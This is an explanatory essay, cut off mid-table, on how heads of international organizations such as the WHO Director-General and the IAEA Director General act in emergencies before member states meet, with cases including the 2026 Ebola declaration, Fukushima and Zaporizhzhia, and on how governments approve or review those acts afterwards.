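# Emergency powers of heads of international organizations and their approval after the fact

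## Why heads of international organizations act before member states can meet

Member states govern international organizations such as the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the United Nations through assemblies, councils and boards. Each organization has a head, called a director-general, secretary-general or executive director, who runs its permanent staff (the secretariat). In a crisis, the head sometimes acts before the member states can meet, for instance by declaring an emergency, sending staff or releasing money. The member states then approve, limit, end or review these actions. Some heads use powers that governments gave them in advance, while others act with doubtful authority, or none, and seek approval later.

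In a recent example, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on Friday 15 May 2026 (WHO Africa, 2026). The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted the health ministers of the two affected countries, the Congo and Uganda. Early on Sunday 17 May he declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the cross-border spread of disease. He said in a briefing on 20 May that no Director-General had declared a PHEIC before without first convening an Emergency Committee, the panel of experts that advises on such decisions (WHO, 2026). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. By then there were almost 600 suspected cases, and he had released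 a further US$3.4 million from a contingency fund, money set aside in advance for a head to spend without fresh approval.

The World Health Assembly, where all the WHO's member states sit, meets once a year. It happened to open the day after the declaration (UN News, 2026). If the laboratory had confirmed the outbreak in June, the next regular session would have been eleven months away. WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the World Health Assembly* (edition with amendments up to 2008) require sixty days' notice for a regular session and thirty for a special one. They give the Director-General ninety days to convene a special session after a majority of members, or the Board, requests one. Governments sometimes choose to wait longer. In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Assembly set a special session for the end of November and suspended the ninety-day limit to do so (WHO, 2021).

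A smaller board can move faster, and the fastest way to convene it is usually through the head. Under WHO's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Board of the World Health Organization*, a regular session requires eight weeks' notice, and ten members together can force a session within thirty days. If events require immediate action, the Director-General may, in consultation with the chairman, call the Board on a date he chooses. Ten days after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, the IAEA's board met at the Director General's request, as its chairman noted in *Press Statement by Chairman of Board of Governors* (Parvez, 2011). The Director General had by then activated the agency's emergency centre, flown to Tokyo and brought in a radiation monitoring team, as he told the governors in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* (2011).

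### Assembly, board and head

Most international organizations have three layers, and the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) sets out a typical version. The Assembly, with delegates from every member state, determines policy, approves the budget, appoints the Director-General, and reviews and approves the Director-General's activities. An Executive Board of thirty-four people, each designated by a different member state, meets at least twice a year and carries out the Assembly's decisions. The Director-General leads the secretariat, "subject to the authority of the Board", and may not take instructions from any government. Other organizations use different names and divide power differently. Assemblies, councils and boards of this kind are an organization's political bodies, because member states make decisions there.

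Article 28 of the World Health Organization's 1946 Constitution lets the Executive Board, which sits between the Health Assembly and the Director-General, take emergency measures when events require immediate action. It adds that the Board "may authorize the Director-General to take the necessary steps to combat epidemics". The Director-General can therefore act under that clause only after the Board has agreed. When member states revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, they deliberately removed this step for one kind of decision. Under Article 12, the Director-General determines whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

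Heads of international organizations act before member states can meet most obviously because it is faster. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal (2022), in *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers*, read the emergency clauses in founding treaties as an implicit admission that ordinary decision-making cannot cope with an extraordinary situation. But speed does not explain everything. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly was a day away, and the International Health Regulations still gave the decision to the Director-General.

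Expertise explains more of why heads of international organizations act first. Judging whether an outbreak is an international emergency requires laboratory results, case counts and information on the movement of people. A secretariat collects such information every day, while most governments get it second-hand. Tedros justified his declaration by citing deaths among health workers, cases in several towns and cities, and heavy population movement in a mining province where fighting had newly displaced more than 100,000 people. Delegates could have debated those facts, but they would have depended on his staff for them.

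Delegation also helps governments avoid blame for unpopular decisions. A declaration can hurt the country it names, since neighbours may close their borders, and few governments want to be seen voting for that against a fellow member. An official who answers to no single government can make the decision and take the blame. Article 12 allows a declaration even against the express wishes of the affected state. Delegation shifts the political pressure to the head's office but does not remove it, because an organization that needs the affected government's cooperation has its own reasons to hesitate. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal cite leaked emails from the West African Ebola outbreak in which senior WHO officials called a declaration "a last resort" and worried that it "could be seen as a hostile act".

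### Express powers, implied powers and approval after the fact

An express power is one that the organization's treaty or rules state in words. The Director-General's power to declare a PHEIC is an example.

An implied power is one that an organization's founding text does not mention but that the organization is held to need for its functions. The UN General Assembly relied on such a power in 1950, when its "Uniting for Peace" resolution provided for emergency sessions within 24 hours if deadlock kept the Security Council from acting. The UN Charter contains no such procedure, and some member states objected that the Assembly was encroaching on the Council's powers.

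An act is ultra vires when it exceeds the legal powers of the organization or the organ that acted. If the WHO's Director-General ordered a member state to close its airports, the order would be ultra vires, because the International Health Regulations allow him only to recommend measures.

It is often unclear whether an act rests on an implied power or is ultra vires. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, the WHO's secretariat issued travel warnings without an explicit mandate. The Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only a short list of named diseases. Defenders of the warnings can cite the WHO's Constitution, which makes the organization the "directing and co-ordinating authority on international health work". But the same article makes emergency aid depend on "the request or acceptance of Governments", and Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal consider it contestable how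 far governments had requested or accepted what the secretariat did.

Courts seldom settle such disputes. Only states can be parties to a contentious case before the International Court of Justice, and the court's advisory opinions interpret the law without enforcing it. In national courts, immunity has stopped people's lawsuits against international organizations. When the International Court has considered whether an organization exceeded its powers, it has tended to presume that acts that pursue the organization's stated purposes are valid.

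Member states therefore tend to be the judges of such acts. Ex post ratification is the competent body's approval of an act done without its prior approval. If the head of an organization spends money without authority in February and the assembly votes to approve the spending in May, the assembly has ratified it. Acquiescence is acceptance shown by silence or failure to object. The same assembly would have acquiesced if it had read the accounts and moved on to the next item. The difference matters to anyone who later cites the episode as a precedent, because what governments accepted is open to argument unless a vote recorded it.

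Some kinds of approval resemble ratification but are not ratification. The Emergency Committee's agreement with Tedros on 19 May 2026 is one example, because the committee is an advisory panel of experts and he already held the power to act. The 2005 revision of the Regulations is harder to classify. Member states gave an explicit legal basis to the kind of travel and trade advice that the secretariat had issued during SARS, largely because the response had seemed to succeed. This was close to a political endorsement, but its legal effect was to authorize similar acts in future outbreaks, and it left open whether the 2003 warnings had been within the WHO's powers.

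### Permission in advance and approval later

When a head acts under prior delegation, reviewers can compare the act with the limits of that delegation. The Regulations, for example, set criteria and a procedure for declaring a PHEIC, and the recommendations that accompany it are temporary. When a head acts without authority and seeks approval afterwards, staff are already in the field or the money is already spent by the time member states decide. Refusing approval then can be harder for governments than refusing permission beforehand, because they may have to disown their own organization in the middle of a crisis.

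Scholars have long disputed whether law can regulate emergencies in advance. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, a collection of short essays by seven political scientists, Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021) describe emergency politics as departures from convention that actors justify as necessary responses to exceptional and urgent threats. In one of the essays, Astrid Séville disagrees with Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who argued in the 1920s that no legal norm can handle a true emergency, so somebody must decide outside the law. She points to Germany's response to COVID-19, in which regional governments curtailed rights under an existing pandemic act, and courts tested the restrictions and sometimes ruled against them.

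Séville's example supports writing emergency powers down beforehand, but it applies imperfectly to international organizations. Independent courts did much to restrain emergency politics in Germany, and she notes that the restraints that existed there are largely missing beyond the state. SARS also lends some support to Schmitt's side, because the drafters of the 1969 Regulations could not have listed a disease that nobody had yet seen. The 2005 Regulations dealt with that problem by defining an emergency through general criteria, which a new disease can meet.

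General wording leaves heads room to stretch their delegated powers. In April 2021 the Director-General used a temporary recommendation on COVID-19 to urge states to regulate wet markets more strictly and to discourage the sale or import of wild animals that might pass diseases to humans. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal observe that this addressed a structural problem beyond the emergency, and that the article on temporary recommendations does not explicitly provide for it. A head can thus start from a clear delegation and still end up relying on an implied power. Heupel and colleagues expect such emergency arrangements to become normal over time.

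### Acts that bind nobody

Heads of international organizations can rarely bind member states, as the Security Council does when it imposes sanctions under the UN Charter. The WHO's temporary recommendations are by definition non-binding, and governments often disregard them. Since 2007 the WHO has used them mostly to advise against travel and trade restrictions, and states have closed their borders anyway. The recommendations still have some indirect legal effect, because a state that goes further than the WHO recommends must notify the organization and give a public health reason.

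Non-binding acts can also affect governments, markets and funding. The SARS warnings affected the political and economic interests of the places they named, even though they obliged no one to stay at home. A PHEIC declaration is meant to attract political, financial and technical support from others, but gives the WHO no additional funding by itself.

The size of such effects is hard to establish. By 20 May 2026 Uganda had postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can draw up to two million people, because of the epidemic. The declaration may have contributed, but Uganda had also found two cases in its own capital and could have made the same decision without the declaration. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal argue that the link between an organization's act and its effect on a state is clear when the decision is binding, but has to be shown empirically when it is not. This helps explain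 why legal review is weak where heads are most active. The law of responsibility requires a breach of an obligation, and advice that causes losses may not breach any.

### Four questions for every case

The head of an international organization may act under a treaty article, a standing delegation from a board, or an implied power, or without any identifiable power. When the power was granted matters as much as its source, because governments that granted it before the crisis had a chance to attach conditions. The Ebola declaration of 2026 rested on an express power that member states had agreed to years earlier.

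The harder a head's act is to reverse, the less a later review can achieve beyond assigning blame. A head can end a declared emergency with another declaration, but cannot recover money already spent on supplies. Travel advice falls in between, because the organization can withdraw it quickly but businesses may already have lost a season's visitors.

Expert committees, political bodies, courts and independent inquiries have all reviewed emergency acts by heads of international organizations, from days to years afterwards. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal doubt that these organizations' political bodies can check a head during an emergency as a parliament checks a government, and they count internal and external inquiries among the main forms of accountability. They add that the law on an organization's responsibility for failing to use its emergency powers is far less developed than the law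 on misusing them. Reviewers who examine only what a head did will miss cases in which delay caused the harm. WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the 2026 epidemic by 17 November, so a slower declaration would have been difficult to defend.

The WHO's Constitution requires the Assembly to review and approve the Director-General's activities, but the article that assigns this task sets no consequence if the Assembly fails to do it. Other rules can make a measure expire on a fixed date unless governments vote to keep it. Governments that disagree may reach no decision, and whether the measure stays in force then depends on which kind of rule the organization chose before the crisis.

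## The WHO Director-General's power to declare a health emergency, from SARS in 2003 to Ebola in 2026

The WHO's secretariat issued its SARS travel warnings in 2003 without an explicit mandate. Its officials had no rules on whom to consult first, what evidence they needed or when the advice would end. The International Health Regulations of 2005 contain such rules and expressly empower the Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

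Governments attached conditions when they wrote the power down. The Director-General must consult the affected state and an expert committee, and his recommendations expire after three months unless he renews them. In exchange, the WHO no longer has to wait for a government to report an outbreak. It may act on reports from other sources if it first asks the state concerned to verify them, and that state must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

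The Regulations bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline, and they now have 197 parties. The Assembly amended them in 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, the date given in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

### How the Director-General declares an emergency

A PHEIC is "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The drafters deliberately kept this threshold broad, partly to encourage states to report early, according to *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), a legal commentary on the Ebola response. An event can meet the threshold without threatening the whole world. In May 2026 the Emergency Committee agreed that the Ebola outbreak was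 a PHEIC, although it rated the global risk as low (Health Policy Watch, *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*).

The process usually starts with a government, which must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). If the Director-General considers that a PHEIC is occurring, Article 12(2) requires him to consult the state where it is happening. If that state agrees, he asks the Emergency Committee for its views "on appropriate temporary recommendations". If he and the state reach no consensus within 48 hours, he must follow the procedure in Article 49, under which the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC.

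Under Article 49 the affected state may present its case to the committee, but it may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee sends its views to the Director-General, who "shall make the final determination". A government that objects can therefore delay a declaration but cannot veto it. The delay may be short, because the committee can meet by video call or by exchanging electronic messages.

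The Director-General has considerable influence over the committee that advises him. He selects its members from a roster of experts, sets its agenda and decides how long members serve. States have some say, since each may have one expert placed on the roster, and the committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. Article 49 also requires the Director-General to send the committee's views to all states, so every government will know if he overrules it.

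WHO's *Third Meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) describes a routine February 2025 session on the mpox emergency that had begun the previous August. Fourteen of the sixteen invited members and one of the two invited advisers joined the five-hour video call. Officials from affected countries presented their views, and WHO staff briefed the experts on their mandate and on declaring interests. The members unanimously advised that the emergency was continuing. The Director-General agreed and issued new recommendations two days later.

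After declaring a PHEIC, the Director-General must issue non-binding temporary recommendations. Under the amended Article 15, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), they expire automatically three months after he issues them. He may extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration.

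The declaration itself has no expiry date. It stands until the Director-General decides, after consulting the affected states and the committee, that the event no longer meets the definition. An affected state may propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee. The Regulations do not provide for a vote by member states on starting, continuing or ending an emergency.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

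The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease causes and that meets four further conditions:

- The disease has spread widely within and between several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
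- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General decides whether an event meets these conditions by the same procedure as for any other PHEIC. The recommendations that go with the new category are still non-binding. The amendments also require him, in any PHEIC, to assess which medicines, vaccines and equipment countries need, publish the assessments, and work to remove barriers to supply.

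During the negotiations, member states also rejected a lower level of alert, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC but on which the WHO would want to make recommendations. In a serious regional outbreak, the Director-General must still either declare a PHEIC or do without temporary recommendations.

Eleven states, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Argentina, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval first, and they planned to withdraw their rejections later. The other four appear to have had political reasons, mostly the belief that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency declared by the Director-General would mean for states that had never accepted the category.

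### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

WHO received a signal of suspected cases on 5 May and sent a team to Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (WHO 2026). The first field tests were negative, but on 14 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found Ebola in some of the samples sent there. Tedros declared the emergency three days later. Nine of the twelve days between the signal and the declaration had passed before any sample tested positive, so a faster legal procedure could have saved very little of that time.

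The evidence was still limited on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement that announced the declaration, counted eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri as of the previous day. Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other and with no apparent link between them. At least four health workers had died with symptoms suggesting haemorrhagic fever. Tedros relied partly on signs that the outbreak was much larger than the number of cases found so far, such as the high share of early samples that tested positive (eight of the first 13).

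Some of the early figures were wrong. On 15 May Tedros cited 13 confirmed cases, but the later statement gave 13 as the number of samples. The statement originally included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which the WHO removed the same day after a second test came back negative. These mistakes did not undermine the declaration, because the two infections in Kampala had already established international spread. In a closer case, a false report of Ebola in a capital city could determine whether an emergency is declared.

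Tedros cited Article 12(2), the route for cases in which the affected states agree. He arguably moved too early. Under Article 12(4), the Director-General "shall consider" the Emergency Committee's advice, among other things, when he determines whether an event is a PHEIC, and on 17 May he had no such advice. His statement listed the factors he had weighed and did not include the committee's advice.

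Article 12 as a whole supports him, however. Under Article 12(2), if the affected state agrees, the committee does its work after the agreement and advises only on recommendations. If he needed the committee's advice before every declaration, there would be little reason for the Regulations to treat agreement and disagreement differently. The 2024 amendments changed only a few words of Article 12(2), so earlier Directors-General could have done the same under the 2005 text, but they chose to convene the committee first.

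The Director-General could declare the emergency alone, but Article 15 makes temporary recommendations subject to the committee procedure. The statement of 17 May therefore contained "WHO advice", which he promised to refine after the committee had met. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May, three days after the meeting.

The WHO softened its language on travel over those five days. On 17 May it told states that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, saying that such measures came from fear and had "no basis in science". The later recommendations, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry to travellers from the affected countries at the time of issue. They asked states to report any travel measures they adopted and advised them to discourage travel to the affected areas.

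### Six months of renewals

The epidemic grew quickly. By 20 May the Congo had 51 confirmed cases and 139 suspected deaths, and by 3 June WHO (2026) reported 344 confirmed cases there. By the committee's third meeting on 17 November, WHO had counted more than 11,000 cases in 67 health zones across eight provinces. A week later the count had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

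That made it the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. According to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*, infections and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. About two-thirds of the confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres. Armed conflict, attacks on health teams and unpaid wages hampered the response. Uganda, however, had no new cases after 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

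The early declaration evidently did not contain the epidemic in the Congo, but it may still have helped. The outbreak could have been worse with a later declaration, and Uganda succeeded under the same early declaration. Nobody can separate the declaration's effect from the effects of each country's health system and the fighting in Ituri.

Tedros kept the emergency in force after the committee's August and November meetings, as it advised both times. The recommendations took longer to appear. He issued the second set on 24 August, six days after the committee met, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). He issued the third on 25 November, eight days after the committee met, according to dpa-AFX's *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026).

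Temporary recommendations expire after three months, so those issued on 22 May would have expired on 22 August, and those issued on 24 August would have expired on 24 November. On a strict count, no temporary recommendations were in force for about two days in August and one in November. The gaps probably had no practical effect, since the recommendations were not binding and the declaration continued throughout. But WHO labelled some of the August recommendations "extended", and it is doubtful whether the Director-General can extend a recommendation that has already expired.

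The date of the declaration also affected how long the recommendations could last. Tedros acted the day before the May 2026 Assembly opened, so that session was the first Assembly after the declaration. Read literally, Article 15 bars the recommendations from continuing beyond the 2027 Assembly. If he had waited until the 2026 session closed, the limit would have been the 2028 Assembly.

### When the committee disagrees

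Because the committee agreed on 19 May, Tedros did not face the difficult choice of whether to go against its advice. In July 2022 he had declared a PHEIC over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in many countries where it had been rare, although most of the committee's members opposed a declaration. He was entitled to do so because Article 49 lets the committee give its views but leaves the decision to the Director-General.

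In June 2019, the Director-General followed the committee's advice not to declare an emergency over Ebola. The committee had concluded that the outbreak did not meet the criteria, according to Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern*, although the disease had been spreading in the eastern Congo for months and had just killed people in Uganda. He declared an emergency in July, after the committee changed its advice.

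The contrast with 2026 shows how much judgment the criteria allow, since the definition of a PHEIC had not changed. Both outbreaks involved the same two countries, and both had spread into Uganda. In 2019 the committee said the Ugandan cases were "not unexpected" and praised the initial containment. In 2026 Tedros treated two cases in Kampala as proof of international spread. He had stronger grounds for alarm, because the Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or treatment and there was no apparent link between the two patients.

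The order of events in 2026 may also have affected the committee's independence. Experts can disagree more quietly before a declaration than after it. This committee gave its advice two days after the declaration, when disagreeing would have meant publicly contradicting the Director-General while governments were already responding to his announcement. Its agreement is therefore weaker evidence of independent support than the same advice given beforehand, even though the facts of this outbreak gave the experts good reason to agree.

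### What states did with the declaration

The United States banned entry for travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The WHO had reported no cases in South Sudan when it issued its recommendations. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine site for its citizens on a military base in Kenya, with no role for Kenyan health authorities, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan.

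Others gave or pledged aid, which a declaration is meant to encourage. The European Union provided €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of emergency supplies. Germany pledged around €160 million in broader development aid to the Congo and Uganda for 2026 and 2027. The commentary deals mainly with Western donors and the EU, so it does not show how many countries restricted travel overall.

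Travel bans of this kind can be legal. Article 43 allows states to go beyond the WHO's recommendations if they base their measures on scientific evidence and make them no more restrictive than necessary. They must notify the WHO within 48 hours if the measures significantly interfere with international traffic, and they must review the measures within three months.

Völkerrechtsblog doubts that blanket bans can pass this test, citing studies of past outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it. A government might reply that a delay is worth having when no vaccine exists. The commentary also says that states must revise or remove measures the WHO finds unjustified, but the International Health Regulations only allow the WHO to "request" that a state reconsider. The 2024 amendments offered states the Director-General's help in arranging consultations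 over such disputes but gave him no new means of enforcement.

### What member states can do afterwards

A government that disagrees with a declaration has few formal ways to challenge it. The Executive Board could use its emergency power under Article 28(i) of the WHO's Constitution to add to what the Director-General is doing, but the clause does not mention cancelling a declaration made under the Regulations.

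The Assembly adopted the Regulations, which assign the final determination to the Director-General. The Board carries out the Assembly's decisions, so it would be hard for the Board to take back that power by ordering him to withdraw a declaration. Some governments might argue that it can, because the Constitution places him under the Board's authority.

In 2022 the Board set up a standing committee on health emergencies, which gave a smaller group of governments a way to follow the secretariat's work more closely. Third World Network, an advocacy organization that focuses on developing countries, wrote in *The Road to IHR Reform* that the Board did so "amidst concerns". The organization objected that the proposed committee would usurp powers that belonged under the 2005 Regulations. Legally, a committee of the Board can have no more power than the Board itself, and Articles 12, 15 and 49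 give neither a part in declaring or ending a PHEIC. The worry is still understandable, because a few governments on a Board committee could put pressure on decisions that the Regulations leave to the Director-General and his experts.

The World Health Assembly has wider powers but uses them slowly. It reviews how the Regulations work and can amend them. The United States proposed a broad package of amendments in January 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the negotiated changes took effect more than three and a half years later. Outside inquiries into the swine flu, West African Ebola and COVID-19 emergencies also reported after the main decisions. Reviews, amendments and inquiries can change the rules for the next emergency but do little about a declaration already in force.

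The amendments created another forum, a committee of all the states parties that must meet at least once every two years. It is meant to help states implement the Regulations, and the text describes it as "facilitative and consultative in nature only". The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with a stronger role in checking compliance, but even that body would have dealt mainly with states' conduct and left the Director-General's decisions to him.

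The Assembly met from the day after the declaration until 23 May 2026. Tedros defended his decision before the delegates on 19 May, saying "I did not do this lightly" (WHO, 2026). They could question and criticize him, but the declaration did not depend on their approval. Under the Regulations, the Director-General must submit standing recommendations, which concern continuing health risks, to the next Assembly for its consideration. He has no such duty for the temporary recommendations that accompany an emergency.

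### Whether a non-binding declaration is a real power

Critics could cite 2026 as evidence that the Director-General's power is mostly symbolic. He told states to keep their borders open, but two wealthy countries restricted entry anyway. The WHO had sent a team to Ituri before he declared an emergency, so it did not need a declaration to start work. Funding remained short, partly because the United States had cut its global health programmes, and by November thousands of people had died.

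A declaration gives no orders, but it does have legal consequences. Under Article 11, the WHO normally may not make information that a state has reported in confidence generally available to other states, and a PHEIC is one of the events that lift this restriction. A declaration also allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations and triggers his duties to support access to medicines and vaccines. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty negotiated alongside the 2024 amendments, his determinations will also have legal effects for the parties without any further vote.

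Domestic law can give the declaration more weight, allowing it to affect the rights of people who have no say in the Director-General's appointment. During COVID-19, governments routinely cited the WHO's declaration in executive decrees and used it to justify restrictions, and national courts considered it when they judged whether those restrictions were lawful and proportionate. Völkerrechtsblog calls this "de facto authority". A government could have imposed the same restrictions without the WHO, but it would have lacked a useful argument in court.

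The travel bans show that states felt free to ignore the WHO's advice, which Tedros could not enforce. They may also show that the declaration had a strong effect, since the American ban came within days of it, but the United States might have acted on the news from Kampala alone. If the declaration did contribute, Tedros helped cause the border closures he was advising against.

The Director-General therefore has real power but limited control over its results, which is a particular problem for the countries he names. In 2026 he thanked the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness", and within days the United States barred both countries' citizens from entering. Völkerrechtsblog warns that blanket bans discourage governments from reporting future outbreaks openly, because they can expect to lose travel and trade if they do. The Director-General depends heavily on those reports when he decides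 whether to declare an emergency.

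## The IAEA Director General at Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia

Unlike the WHO Director-General, the Director General of the IAEA has no power to declare an international emergency. The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, makes him the agency's "chief administrative officer," under the authority and control of the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board holds the authority to carry out the agency's functions. The Director General can call a special session of the General Conference, the assembly of all members, only if the Board or a majority of members asks him to.

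The Statute also requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States". The agency sets safety standards, but it applies them to a country's own nuclear activities only at that country's request. Its inspectors regularly enter nuclear plants under separate agreements to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, but those agreements give them no authority over how operators handle an accident.

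### What the 1986 conventions added

After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the General Conference held a special session and adopted two treaties on 26 September. These treaties still define most of what the Director General does in an accident.

Article 2 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, as published by the Centre for International Law, requires the country where an accident happens to notify "forthwith" the agency and any states that the radiation may reach. The country must then supply whatever it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the likely spread of the radioactive material. Under Article 4, the agency passes the notification on at once and gives the further details to any member state that asks. The treaty does not require the agency to check the information or make its own forecast.

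The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers practical help. When a state asks for assistance, the agency must respond with its own resources and forward the request to others. It may also offer its "good offices", or help as a go-between, without being asked. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state directs all assistance on its territory. Those who assist must try to coordinate with that state before they publish anything about the assistance. Either side may ask to end the assistance.

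In an accident, the Director General can relay information, offer experts and equipment, and bring governments or specialists together. He cannot send a team into a damaged plant without consent, and he cannot order an operator to vent a reactor or a government to evacuate a town.

### Fukushima, March 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and cooling failed at three reactors that had been running. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat who was then Director General, offered Japan help the same day. On 14 March, after explosions at two of the reactor buildings, Japan asked for expert missions. On 15 March, Amano said publicly that he wanted faster and more detailed information from Tokyo. He flew there on 17 March and met Prime Minister Naoto Kan on 18 March.

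By then many governments and outside experts were complaining that the agency's bulletins mostly repeated what Japan had reported. Governments with strong nuclear regulators could make their own estimates. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. Governments without such regulators had to choose between the two distances, and the agency did not tell them which better reflected the danger.

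Amano argued in his defence that each member state is responsible for safety, and that governments had designed the agency's emergency role in the 1980s, before anyone expected constant news from a damaged plant. This was a correct reading of the 1986 treaties. The agency also had practical reasons for caution. Instruments at the plant had failed, so any forecast would have relied on poor data, and a wrong forecast from the agency could have led people to flee Tokyo needlessly.

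The treaties did not forbid the agency from publishing its own analysis. On 30 March it announced that radiation measurements from Iitate, a village some 40 kilometres from the plant and well outside the evacuation zone, exceeded one of the agency's criteria for evacuation. It advised Japan to assess the situation carefully. Japan did not move the villagers immediately, but in April it announced that they would have to leave. The agency had not ordered an evacuation, and it had needed no new power to publish its findings. Its earlier silence may therefore have come partly from Amano's own caution, or from a reluctance to contradict a member state during a disaster, and not only from the law.

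### The Action Plan of September 2011

Member states responded to the complaint by asking the secretariat to do more. The Japanese government agreed to a visit by an international team of experts, which took place from 24 May to 2 June 2011. Ministers met in Vienna later in June and asked Amano to draft a plan. The Board approved the IAEA Action Plan on Nuclear Safety on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it on 22 September.

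Among many other measures, the plan asked the secretariat to give governments and the public clear information during an emergency about its possible consequences, including analysis of the available information and forecasts of how the emergency might develop. After September the secretariat could no longer say, as it could have in March, that it had no mandate to make predictions.

After SARS, governments codified powers that the WHO's secretariat had already used. At Fukushima, the IAEA stayed within its mandate, so governments had no doubtful act to ratify. They widened the mandate because they thought the agency had done too little. A head who waits for permission may therefore end up with more authority than before, but the forecast promised in September came too late for the people who had needed one in March.

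The change was also limited. The plan was a political decision of the Board and the General Conference, and it did not amend the 1986 treaties. A country that had an accident would still control access to its plants and most of the data. The forecasts were to draw on member states' capabilities, so the secretariat would depend on national laboratories for much of the modelling. Some governments had wanted compulsory international inspections of plant safety, but the plan only encouraged countries to invite them. Member states were more willing to let the agency discuss an accident than to let it inspect their reactors. The agency's full report on Fukushima did not appear until 2015.

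### Zaporizhzhia and the seven pillars

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, became Director General in December 2019. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and took the site of the Chernobyl plant that day. Ukraine asked the agency for help. On 2 March, at a special meeting of the Board, Grossi set out what he called seven indispensable pillars of nuclear safety and security in a war:

1. The physical integrity of reactors, fuel ponds and waste stores.
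2. Safety and security systems that work at all times.
3. Staff who can do their jobs and take decisions free of undue pressure.
4. A secure supply of power from outside the site.
5. Uninterrupted deliveries and transport to and from the site.
6. Working radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements.
7. Reliable communication with the regulator and others.

Two days later Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Ukrainian staff kept running it under armed guard, which violated the third pillar from the first day.

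Grossi wanted to go to the Zaporizhzhia plant at once, but it took him six months. Under the Assistance Convention, the state that asks for help directs it on its own territory, and the plant stood on Ukrainian territory that Ukraine did not control. He needed Ukraine's consent for the visit and Russia's to enter the plant. In June 2022 Ukraine's nuclear operator objected to a visit because it thought one would make the occupation look legitimate. Shelling around the site in August made the danger harder to ignore, and Grossi appealed to the UN Security Council on 11 August. With both sides' agreement, he led a team across the front line and reached the plant on 1 September.

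He left the same day, but some of his experts stayed. Agency staff have been there ever since, according to Anews' *IAEA seeks 9th local ceasefire at Ukraines Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026). The 1986 treaties describe help for a state that has had an accident and do not mention international observers living for years in an occupied power station where no accident has happened.

Grossi spent the following months trying to negotiate a protection zone around the plant, without success. On 30 May 2023 he brought the Security Council a more limited proposal of five principles for both sides to observe. Unlike the seven pillars, which describe a safe plant, the principles describe how armies should behave. Nobody should attack the plant or launch attacks from it. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons or to base troops who could attack from there. Neither side should put the outside power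 supply at risk, equipment essential to safety should be protected from attack and sabotage, and neither side should undermine these principles.

### Which acts governments had approved beforehand

Grossi acted first in almost every case, and the agency's political bodies usually gave formal approval later, if at all.

| Act | Support beforehand | Response afterwards |
|---|---|---|
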